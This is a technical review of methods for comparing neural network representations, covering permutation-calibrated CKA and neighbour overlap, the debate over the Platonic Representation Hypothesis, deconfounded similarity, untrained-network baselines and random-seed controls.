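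The rescaling makes scores with different chance levels easier to compare. For the pair of layers from the previous section that share half their variance, linear CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. The counting argument that gave CKA's chance level gives this pair a raw score of about (nρ² + d)/(n + d), which is 0.85 with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 neurons and ρ = 0.5. The chance level is 0.80, so the rescaled score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which matches the unlimited-input value. The calibrated score is slightly lower because the threshold τ lies a little above the average shuffled score. A narrower pair with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.02 has a calibrated score of 0.29, which is higher than the first pair's even though its raw score is much lower. Real layers are less tidy than this example, and rescaling is not guaranteed to recover the unlimited-input value for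 them.

Gröger and colleagues also tried subtracting the average shuffled score, with or without rescaling, and both variants worked about as well. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores did not work as well, because the null distribution of a bounded index such as CKA can be lopsided. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for most indices, since a shuffle only relabels the rows and columns of a table the researcher has already computed. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles of one layer pair took 20 milliseconds on a single graphics card.

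### The same shuffle for every layer

When researchers search all layer pairs for the highest score, shuffling only the winning pair would set the threshold too low. They have to repeat the search for each shuffle by reordering the inputs, recomputing the score of every layer pair, and keeping the maximum. After K shuffles, they compute the threshold and the p-value from the K maxima. Westfall and Young described this procedure, known as maxT, in 1993.

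Within one shuffle, all layers of the second model must receive the same new order. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so when one of them scores high by luck, the others tend to as well. Shuffling each layer separately would break this link, and the search would behave as if it had more independent attempts than it has. This would usually make the threshold too high.

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated models with unrelated layers. The result did not change with the number of layers when they calibrated the maximum, but it still rose when they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum.

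### Checks on simulated data

For their negative controls, Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of independent random tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons. They drew the entries from a Gaussian distribution, a Laplace distribution, or a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The last two produce more extreme values than the Gaussian, as real activations often do. Calibrated scores stayed at 0 for every index tested, including the CCA family, and the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5 per cent. The ranking argument above already guarantees that rate, so the simulations mainly confirm that the implementation is correct.

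The positive controls are more informative, because no theorem gives the rate at which the method detects real sharing. In these controls, both tables contained noise and a common signal confined to 1, 5 or 10 directions. The detection rate rose quickly with signal strength, and signals spread over more directions remained detectable at higher noise levels. Under heavy noise, raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6 while calibrated scores dropped to nearly 0. The common signal was still present in those tables, so a calibrated score of 0 means only that no sharing is detectable in the data.

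For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA, but shuffling also works for indices that have no debiasing formula.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues propose that AI models, particularly deep networks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare this to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind the things we perceive. On this view, photographs and sentences are different projections of one world, and networks that model either well enough will arrive at the same representation.

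The evidence across modalities comes from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. A vision model processes each picture and a language model processes its caption, so row i of one representation corresponds to row i of the other. The score is the neighbour overlap with k = 10 for the best-scoring pair of layers. The overlap is modest. For example, *Back into Plato's Cave* reports 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, where chance would give about 0.01. The argument for convergence rests on a trend in which language models that predict text better also overlap more with vision models.

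A chance level that changes with model size can produce such a trend by itself, because more capable models are usually wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They calibrated the maximum over layers, then correlated the scores for each index with the language models' capability ranking.

| Index | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
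|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The indices that depend on all distances lose much of their trend, but neighbour overlap keeps its trend. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with α at 0.01 or 0.10, and when they replaced the pictures with videos. They proposed a claim weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another but not on how far apart the inputs are.

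All 204 pairs scored higher than their shuffled controls at the 5 per cent level, on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Shuffling therefore confirmed that vision and language models have something in common by either measure, and the dispute is only about whether they have more in common as they improve. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates a trend, though a weakened one.

The claim that models disagree on local distances has weaker support. It rests on CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, for which raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. But a kernel can be so narrow that no two different inputs count as similar. Suppose the activation vectors have length 1, as in the protocol of Huh and colleagues, and two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A kernel of width 0.1 then gives them a similarity of about two billionths. Both models' similarity tables are close to zero off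 the diagonal, so any two models get a raw score near 1, and so does any shuffled pair. The calibrated score would then be near 0 even for two models that agree quite well on local distances.

### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 with a third proposal, the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. It builds on their ranking of alignment criteria from strict to lenient, which they also use to explain why studies of the same models disagree. They propose that the whole set of criteria two models meet describes what the models share, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. Huh and colleagues claim that models converge towards agreement on all distances, which is at the strict end of the ranking, but their evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the lenient end.

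The first part of the hypothesis is more a way to organise results than a prediction that could fail. The specific explanations accompanying it are easier to test, and the most important one concerns how to calibrate a maximum over layers.

As the previous section explained, the threshold for a maximum of CKA scores follows the highest chance level of any layer pair. The highest real score may come from another pair, in which case the calibration subtracts one pair's chance level from a different pair's score. Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has a maximum of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the larger model drops from first to second. This could happen even if the larger model's best-matching layers had a low chance level and a real advantage.

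Shi and colleagues measured how this affects four families of language models. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between linear CKA and language model size, then averaged the results.

| Family | Parameters | Trend, raw maximum | Trend, calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
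| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On LLaMA-1, calibration turned a rising trend into a falling one. Shi and colleagues had used the activations of single models to predict a drop for this family. They had also predicted a drop for Pythia in a preregistered test, but it did not occur. They attribute this to Pythia's raw score rising by 0.024 with each doubling of model size while the threshold rose by only 0.0063. In the other three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score.

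Shi and colleagues then removed the search over layers and compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through each model or at the end. With the preprocessing used by Huh and colleagues, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence in global geometry remains an open question.

Their evidence is also limited, because they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so no trend among them can have a p-value below 1/6. They expected the trend on LLaMA-1 to keep its sign when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. Changing the order of the two steps therefore does not solve the problem.

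The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Its chance level is 0 for all layers, so calibration should barely affect it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. The second study pooled all model families, whereas the first worked within each family, but that does not explain how subtracting such a small threshold could erase a trend.

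Preprocessing may matter more than any of this. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations before they scale each input's vector to length 1. At mid-depth in BLOOMZ, with the average shuffled score subtracted, this gives trends with model size of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues left out the capping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, which reversed the one trend that had survived every calibration.

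### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis distinguishes local from global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the indices used to support it differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The comparison lacks an index that is global but ignores exact distances.

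They built one from minimum spanning trees. Draw links between inputs until every input connects to every other through some chain of links, and keep the total length of the links as small as possible. The result is a tree with n − 1 links. The score is the share of these links that two representations have in common:

tree overlap = number of common links / (n − 1)

You et al. calibrated the maximum over layers with 500 shuffles, as Gröger et al. had done. All 204 pairs scored above chance. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, and across the pairs its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. They concluded that models are converging in global structure too, when it is measured with an index that ignores exact distances.

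To test distances, they gave each common link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance, not the threshold from the shuffles, and each model's lengths are first divided by a typical large distance in that model. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and nearly 0 for τ = 0.01. With these three tolerances, neighbour overlap kept on average 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its calibrated value, and tree overlap kept 83, 35 and 6 per cent. Some loss is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score. It is more telling that the trend with model size also flattened for both indices as the tolerance shrank. This is better evidence about distances than the narrow kernel, because the measure changes gradually from one that doesn't depend on distances to one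 that requires them to match closely.

Shi and colleagues answer that the tree captures less global structure than it appears to. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Across 136 vision-language pairs, they accounted for about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore largely measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would explain the correlation of 0.968.

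That answer is only partly convincing. Nearest-neighbour links already made up 84 to 85 per cent of each tree, so they were almost bound to make up most of the common links. The figures imply that the remaining links were roughly three-quarters as likely to be common as the nearest-neighbour links. The overlap among these remaining links exceeded chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, as a claim of convergence requires.

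Shi and colleagues also tested a possible reason for the disagreement over distances. Gröger and colleagues had suggested that different training objectives stretch distances differently while preserving their order. If so, some increasing function should turn one model's distances into the other's. As a positive control, Shi and colleagues analysed a small mathematical model of contrastive learning, in which a learner pulls related inputs together and pushes others apart. They proved that two learners with different contrastive objectives converge to the same order of distances but not to the same distances. In simulations with about 17 billion training examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners had exactly the same order of distances among eight test inputs.

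For the pretrained vision and language models, by contrast, the best increasing function explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the disagreement, at the median, than the best straight line did. The two kinds of model therefore differ in which inputs they place farther apart, not only in how they scale distance.

### Larger evaluation sets

With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, an input's neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of the set, and they may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues argue that agreement at this scale is coarse. If the set contains only a few cars, those cars will be a car's neighbours in both models. In a set with thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model.

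They kept the 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million others. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. These scores are still thousands of times higher than chance, so a shuffle test would easily reject the null, even though the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The overlap stayed stable when they kept k at 1 per cent of the set's size.

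As a positive control, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, on the same enlarged sets. Their overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the index can still detect fine agreement in a set of millions.

The tendency of better language models to overlap more with DINOv2 also depended on scale. With a million candidates, it disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1 per cent of the set. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test to 55 language models, including newer and stronger ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued.

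They interpret the Aristotelian result the same way. With 1,024 inputs, the "local" agreement that remains after calibration and the "global" agreement that weakens may both reflect the same coarse categories.

Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the set while keeping k fixed compares the models at shorter distances, so the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. They measured overlap on 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Chance overlap would halve with each doubling of the set. The median overlap instead fell by about a third for vision-language pairs, by 14 per cent for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for language models that differed only in their random seed. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4 per cent when k was the same fraction of the set.

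The two groups agree on the measurements. Koepke and colleagues had already described a fixed k as an increasingly fine test, and both groups found that closely related models pass it. The fall therefore shows that agreement between vision and language models weakens at short range. This is evidence against the claim that models converge on a single shared representation, which would have to match at every scale, but not against the claim that they increasingly agree on categories.

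Further tests on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes, suggest that "coarse" is too simple a description. Koepke and colleagues used RSA and took the agreement between vision models as the ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models was 51 to 58 per cent of that ceiling across all images, but 77 to 85 per cent when the comparison included only images of the same class. If the models shared nothing but categories, the within-class figure should have been near 0.

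Their last objection is that the test pairs each picture with one caption, although a picture can have many valid captions. When they added up to 11 generated captions per picture, neighbour overlap fell even though the models were the same. They treat this drop as a defect of the index, because a caption's nearest neighbours become other captions of the same picture.

### What shuffling assumes and cannot rule out

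The 5 per cent guarantee holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that without a real link between the representations, every pairing would be as likely as the true one. Grouped inputs can violate this condition, as with 1,000 frames taken from ten video clips of equal length. Frames from the same clip resemble each other, so the data are closer to ten independent inputs than to a thousand. Shuffling the frames freely breaks up the clips, and the true pairing then easily scores higher than the shuffled ones because both models represent frames from the same clip similarly.

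Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Swapping whole clips keeps the frames of each clip together, so the true pairing scores higher than the shuffled ones only if the models represent the relationships between clips similarly. Shuffling frames within each clip tests whether the models represent the differences between frames of the same clip similarly. For the Wikipedia pictures, exchanging captions only among pictures of the same kind would directly test whether vision and language models share more than categories.

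Even a valid shuffle test cannot show where similarity came from, and untrained networks can be similar because they process the same inputs. Calibrating against shuffled pairings does not generally remove this similarity, although Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of 0 when they passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks. A wide random linear layer roughly preserves the dot products between its inputs, so two such layers produce similar tables of dot products. Shuffling destroys that similarity, so the unshuffled score stands out from the shuffled ones. If the inputs have independent Gaussian components and both layers have as many neurons as there are components, debiased CKA is about 0.5. With 1,024 inputs, that is hundreds of times larger than a typical chance deviation.

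## Untrained networks and similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling removes the similarity that two networks inherit from their inputs along with any they learned. Two photographs of a clear sky, for example, have similar pixels and will produce similar activations in most networks, trained or not. An untrained network is usually a stricter control. It has the architecture of a trained network but keeps its random starting weights, so it responds to the inputs without having learned anything.

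As a control, researchers compare two untrained networks to measure how much similarity the architecture and inputs produce without training. They also compare a trained network with an untrained one to measure how much of the trained network's structure was present before training.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare untrained networks with ten image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ten trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The two trained groups had similar early layers, and their similarity to the untrained networks was much lower. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that training had produced the common structure. They also computed CKA separately within each CIFAR-10 class and got values close to those for all the pictures together, so the similarity did not come only from the division into classes.

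### Deconfounded CKA and RSA

Three years later, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that CKA can rate two random networks as more alike than two trained ones. They treat the similarity among the inputs as a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Their correction removes it by regression:

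1. Compute K⁰, the table of similarities between the raw inputs. For linear CKA, these are dot products of the pixel values. For RSA, they are squared distances.
2. Compute the same kind of table, K, from each network's activations.
3. For each network, find the multiple of K⁰ that comes closest to K: α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²
4. Subtract that multiple: dK = K − αK⁰
5. Compare the two remainders with the original index.

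For CKA, Cui and colleagues also set any negative eigenvalues of the remainder to zero and rescale the rest before the comparison, because a remainder can have negative eigenvalues but a table of dot products cannot. RSA doesn't need this step because it only correlates the ranks of the entries. Rotating or rescaling the representations still doesn't change either corrected index.

The regression assumes that each entry of K rises in proportion to the matching entry of K⁰. Cui and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a common image network, by adding higher powers of K⁰ to the regression. This improved the fit slightly in the deeper layers and hardly at all in the others.

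Cui and colleagues illustrated the problem of similarity inherited from the inputs with 20 CIFAR-10 pictures and the first layer of ResNet-18. They compared a trained pair, a network pretrained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with a pair of "random" networks made by adding strong noise to every weight of the pretrained one. Ordinary CKA was 0.95 for the trained pair and 0.99 for the random pair. Deconfounded CKA reversed the order, with 0.72 for the trained pair and 0.43 for the random pair.

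With only 20 inputs, some of each score may come from chance rather than input structure. The shuffling formula for ordinary CKA gives an average score of 5/19, or about 0.26, for two unrelated layers that each have a participation ratio of 5.

### Telling trained networks from random ones

Cui and colleagues ran a larger and more convincing test. They made 50 random ResNets by adding noise to the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and 50 more by permuting its weights within each layer. They used the similarities between random networks of the same type as the null distribution. They then compared the pretrained network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted a pair as detected if its similarity was above the 95 per cent range of the random pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs detected in each of the network's eight blocks of layers.

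| Block | CKA, noisy weights | CKA, permuted weights | Deconfounded CKA, noisy weights | Deconfounded CKA, permuted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RSA had lower detection rates before deconfounding. Averaged over the eight blocks, deconfounding raised them from 2 to 25 per cent against the noisy networks and from 15 to 26 per cent against the permuted ones.

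In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored far below the random pairs, with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers of the trained networks really differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. That would explain why the trained pairs scored low, but not why the random pairs scored high. The deep layers of random networks evidently have much in common that a table of pixel similarities doesn't capture.

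The correction also changed a conclusion about transfer learning. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected fine-tuning to change the model more for languages less like English. They measured a language's closeness to English by how badly a trained classifier did at telling the two apart. With ordinary CKA, closeness to English had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original, the opposite of what they expected. With deconfounded CKA, the correlation was 0.92. For photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, it rose from 0.80 to 0.90. However, the language test covered only four languages, and a model pretrained on many languages won't necessarily change least when fine-tuned on English.

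Two other tests showed smaller gains. In the first, Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a network and checked, on 19 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, whether its similarity to the original fell at each step. Ordinary CKA reliably separated neighbouring noise levels in 18 per cent of cases, and deconfounded CKA in 29 per cent. In the second, they checked whether networks with high similarity scores were also about equally accurate on corrupted pictures. Deconfounding raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

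### Learned structure that resembles the inputs

The main objection to deconfounding is that it may also remove similarity that the networks learned. Suppose two networks learn to group pictures of ships, and most of the ships appear against blue water. The pictures then also resemble one another in their pixels, and regression removes this overlap whether it was learned or inherited from the inputs. If the learned part of K correlates with K⁰ at 0.5, regression removes a quarter (0.5²) of that part's squared size.

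Two layers that reproduce their inputs exactly are a simple positive control. They are identical, and ordinary CKA gives them a score of 1, but deconfounding reduces both of their similarity tables to zeros, so their score is undefined.

Cui and colleagues ran into a stronger form of this problem when they tried to improve detection in deep layers by regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the inputs. Detection rose from 4 to 78 per cent in block 5 against permuted networks, but fell from 100 to 42 per cent in block 4 against noisy networks. They concede that this version discards information from all earlier layers and eventually can no longer represent similarity in what the networks do.

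A high deconfounded score is therefore good evidence that two networks share something beyond pixel similarity. A low score is weaker evidence that they don't, because the networks may have learned to preserve some of the same pixel similarities.

### Eight measures under both controls

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) ran both the shuffled and untrained controls on three image classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). The untrained control compared the last hidden layer of each trained network with the same layer of an untrained network with the same architecture.

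Five of the eight measures are new here. Angular CKA is the angle whose cosine is debiased CKA, so 0 means identical and π/2, or about 1.571, means no similarity. Distance correlation measures statistical dependence using the distances between inputs. Bures similarity is the overlap term of Procrustes distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖). Soft-matching distance is the difference that remains after the best matching of individual neurons. Output divergence compares two networks' class probabilities and does not use their hidden layers.

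The last column of the table gives the scores between different trained architectures.

| Measure | Shuffled images | Trained and untrained | Two trained architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | 0.000 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Angular CKA | 1.570 to 1.571 | 1.51 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.21 |
| RSA | −0.006 to −0.003 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Distance correlation | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
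| Bures similarity | 0.26 to 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Procrustes distance | 484 to 1,109 | 542 to 1,343 | Not reported |
| Soft-matching distance | 17 to 54 | 16 to 30 | 64 to 124 |
| Output divergence | 0.20 to 0.63 | Not reported | 0.34 to 0.39 |

Debiased CKA, RSA and distance correlation returned to about 0 after shuffling, and angular CKA went to π/2, which is equivalent to a CKA of 0. Procrustes, soft-matching and output divergence are not expected to return to 0, because for them 0 means a perfect match. Bures similarity stays above 0 even for chance overlaps, because it uses the nuclear norm, which sums singular values. These are never negative, so chance overlaps add up instead of cancelling.

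Shuffling the images isn't enough as a control. RSA and distance correlation scores were near 0 for shuffled images but reached 0.18 and 0.30, respectively, for an untrained network, about half of their lowest scores between trained architectures. Debiased CKA had a wider margin: its lowest score between trained architectures was about six times its highest score for an untrained network. Since debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables, the part of two trained networks' similarity that comes from an untrained network's table is the product of their scores with that table. If all the untrained networks had the same table, this product would be at most about 0.003, a tiny part of the 0.36 to 0.54 scores between trained architectures.

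Bures similarity came closest to failing. Its scores between trained architectures were only 1.2 to 1.6 times the score between trained and untrained GoogLeNet (0.38), and Armenta draws no conclusion about the architectures from them. For ResNet-152, the untrained score (0.13) was lower than the shuffled one (0.28), so an untrained network is not always the stricter control. Shuffling keeps the variances of the trained activations, while an untrained network has its own, and the floor depends on the variances of both representations.

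Armenta computed the controls on 2,048 images and the scores between architectures on 25,000, and gives no confidence intervals for either. The Bures floor depends on the number of images, so the Bures ratios are only rough. Procrustes and soft-matching distances grow with the square root of that number, so their control values are about 3.5 times too small to compare directly with the scores between architectures. Armenta also did not run the controls on pairs of different architectures or compare untrained networks with each other.

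### Language models that are more alike before training

Untrained language models can score as more similar to one another than trained ones do. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and compared their activations at the last token of each problem. Linear CKA averaged 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the convergence researchers have observed comes from architecture rather than learning.

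Chance could account for most of the untrained score. Two unrelated layers with 3,072 neurons each would score 0.79 on 800 inputs if their variance were spread evenly over all directions. The rest may come from the problems, which belong to four benchmarks with different formats and lengths. Problems with many words in common can give similar activations even when each word has a random vector.

Even if chance played no part, the conclusion about architecture wouldn't follow, because trained networks don't necessarily keep the similarity they had before training and add to it. Training could erase most of that similarity and create a different kind, which would be compatible with a score of 0.612. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version, as in Armenta's control, would help to show whether this happened.

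Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a split between indices for one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. These are the ranges over the middle layers:

| Index | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

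Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low trained scores on CKA and Procrustes to a few neurons with very large activations, which dominate both indices. The high untrained scores may be mostly due to chance. The inputs were 24 pairs of words or short concepts, at most 48 in all, and the models are 896 and 768 neurons wide. Unrelated random tables of that size would have a CKA of about 0.94. Neighbour overlap is less affected by either problem, and it indicates that training made these two models more alike.

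The low overlap in the untrained model may be partly due to the inputs. Two long problems can share dozens of words, but two different words usually share nothing that an untrained model could carry over into its representations. An untrained baseline may therefore apply only to the kind of input it was measured on.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained self-supervised encoders align 30 to 100 times more than their randomly initialised counterparts. The ratio is this large mostly because the untrained score is near 0. In Armenta's results, debiased CKA between trained architectures is 6 to 54 times the untrained score, depending on which trained and untrained scores one compares.

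### Brain scores of untrained models

Neuroscientists face the same question when they compare language models with brains. A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict recorded brain activity, usually through a fitted linear map. Untrained language models had unexpectedly high brain scores, and some researchers took this as evidence that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like.

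*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) gives a simpler explanation, based mainly on brain scans of people reading short passages. The untrained models predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage already predicted. For trained models, these two features and static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, accounted for most of the score.

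This follows the logic of deconfounding, except that the researcher specifies which features to remove. The objection about learned structure is weaker for sentence length, since hardly anyone would count sensitivity to it as a computation that brains and language models share. The objection is stronger for word embeddings, because they contain learned information about meaning.

*Topoformer* (2025) compared the brain's language network with a version of the language model BERT whose units have a spatial layout. The trained model aligned significantly with the two main components of brain activity. The untrained one showed some alignment with the first, but this varied widely between participants and was not significant. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin,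 English or French. Trained transformers predicted brain activity in all three languages, but their context-sensitive activations did not consistently outperform static word embeddings. If a trained model beats an untrained one, then learning improves the brain score, but the gain may come largely from learned word meanings rather than from the way a transformer combines words.

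## Networks that differ only in random seed

A random seed fixes the random parts of training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds are usually about equally accurate. Researchers therefore expect them to have learned much the same thing and use them as a positive control. The first comparisons seemed to contradict this.

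### Early reports of little similarity

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) first compared two small networks that had learned the same simple functions from different starting weights. The most active neurons in their last hidden layers looked quite different, but the two sets of activations were nearly identical once SVCCA had combined the neurons into matched directions. On photographs from CIFAR-10, two copies of a convolutional network had similar first and last layers but different middle layers, as Li and colleagues had found in 2015.

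Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, made a stronger claim. They looked for groups of neurons in the two networks that could reproduce each other's activations:

1. Start with all the neurons of one layer in both networks.
2. For each neuron in the first network, find the weighted sum of the second network's remaining neurons that comes closest to its activations. Remove the neuron if the error is longer than ε times its own activation vector.
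3. Do the same for each neuron in the second network.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. The score is the share of neurons that remain.

They trained five copies of each of several image networks. The similarity score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost 0 in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, which they attributed to the networks sharing the same images and labels. They left open whether the networks had learned different things or the measure was poor.

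The measure is strict. With ε = 0.5, the procedure keeps a neuron only if the other network accounts for at least 75 per cent of its squared activity. In the simulated pair from the section on mathematics, half of every neuron's variance is shared, but the best prediction of any neuron from the other network accounts for only 25 per cent of its variance. The error is therefore 0.87 times as long as the neuron's activation vector. For any ε below 0.87, the procedure removes every neuron and returns 0, while mean CCA gives the same pair 0.5.

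### The layer identification test

The layer identification test of Kornblith and colleagues checks whether a similarity index matches each layer of one copy of a network to the layer at the same depth in another copy. They ran it on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They left out the final layer, so each layer had nine candidate matches and guessing would succeed 11 per cent of the time.

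They also ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Each had an encoder with 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed 8 per cent of the time. They recorded activations at four points within each sublayer, and the last column of the table gives the lowest and highest of the four results.

| Index | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
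| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9 to 89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2 | Not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel of medium width | 99.1 | 89.1 to 98.1 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while methods in the CCA family did about as well as guessing, or worse. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cut-offs for which directions SVCCA discards, and none of them revealed the order of the layers.

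### Weighting by variance

The formulas suggest why. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal direction of X, written as one number per input and scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance it explains. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

CCA counts every overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² equally, while CKA weights it by the two variances.

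Suppose a layer has 100 directions, ten of which carry 90 per cent of the variance in equal parts. In a second copy of the network, the same layer has the same ten strong directions, but its 90 weak ones are unrelated to those in the first copy. Mean squared CCA between the two is 0.10 and linear CKA is above 0.99. If a layer at a different depth shares five of the strong directions and 20 of the weak ones with the first layer, its mean squared CCA with that layer is 0.25 and its linear CKA is 0.50. CKA would therefore correctly match the first layer to the same layer in the second copy, while CCA would match it to the layer at a different depth.

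Real networks resemble this example. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from two different seeds mainly share the directions with the largest variance. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

Weighting by variance is only part of the explanation. Linear CKA without its denominator uses the same weights but identified only 22 per cent of layers. Without the denominator, a layer with large activations gets a high score against every layer. PWCCA, which takes its weights from only one of the two representations, did no better than guessing.

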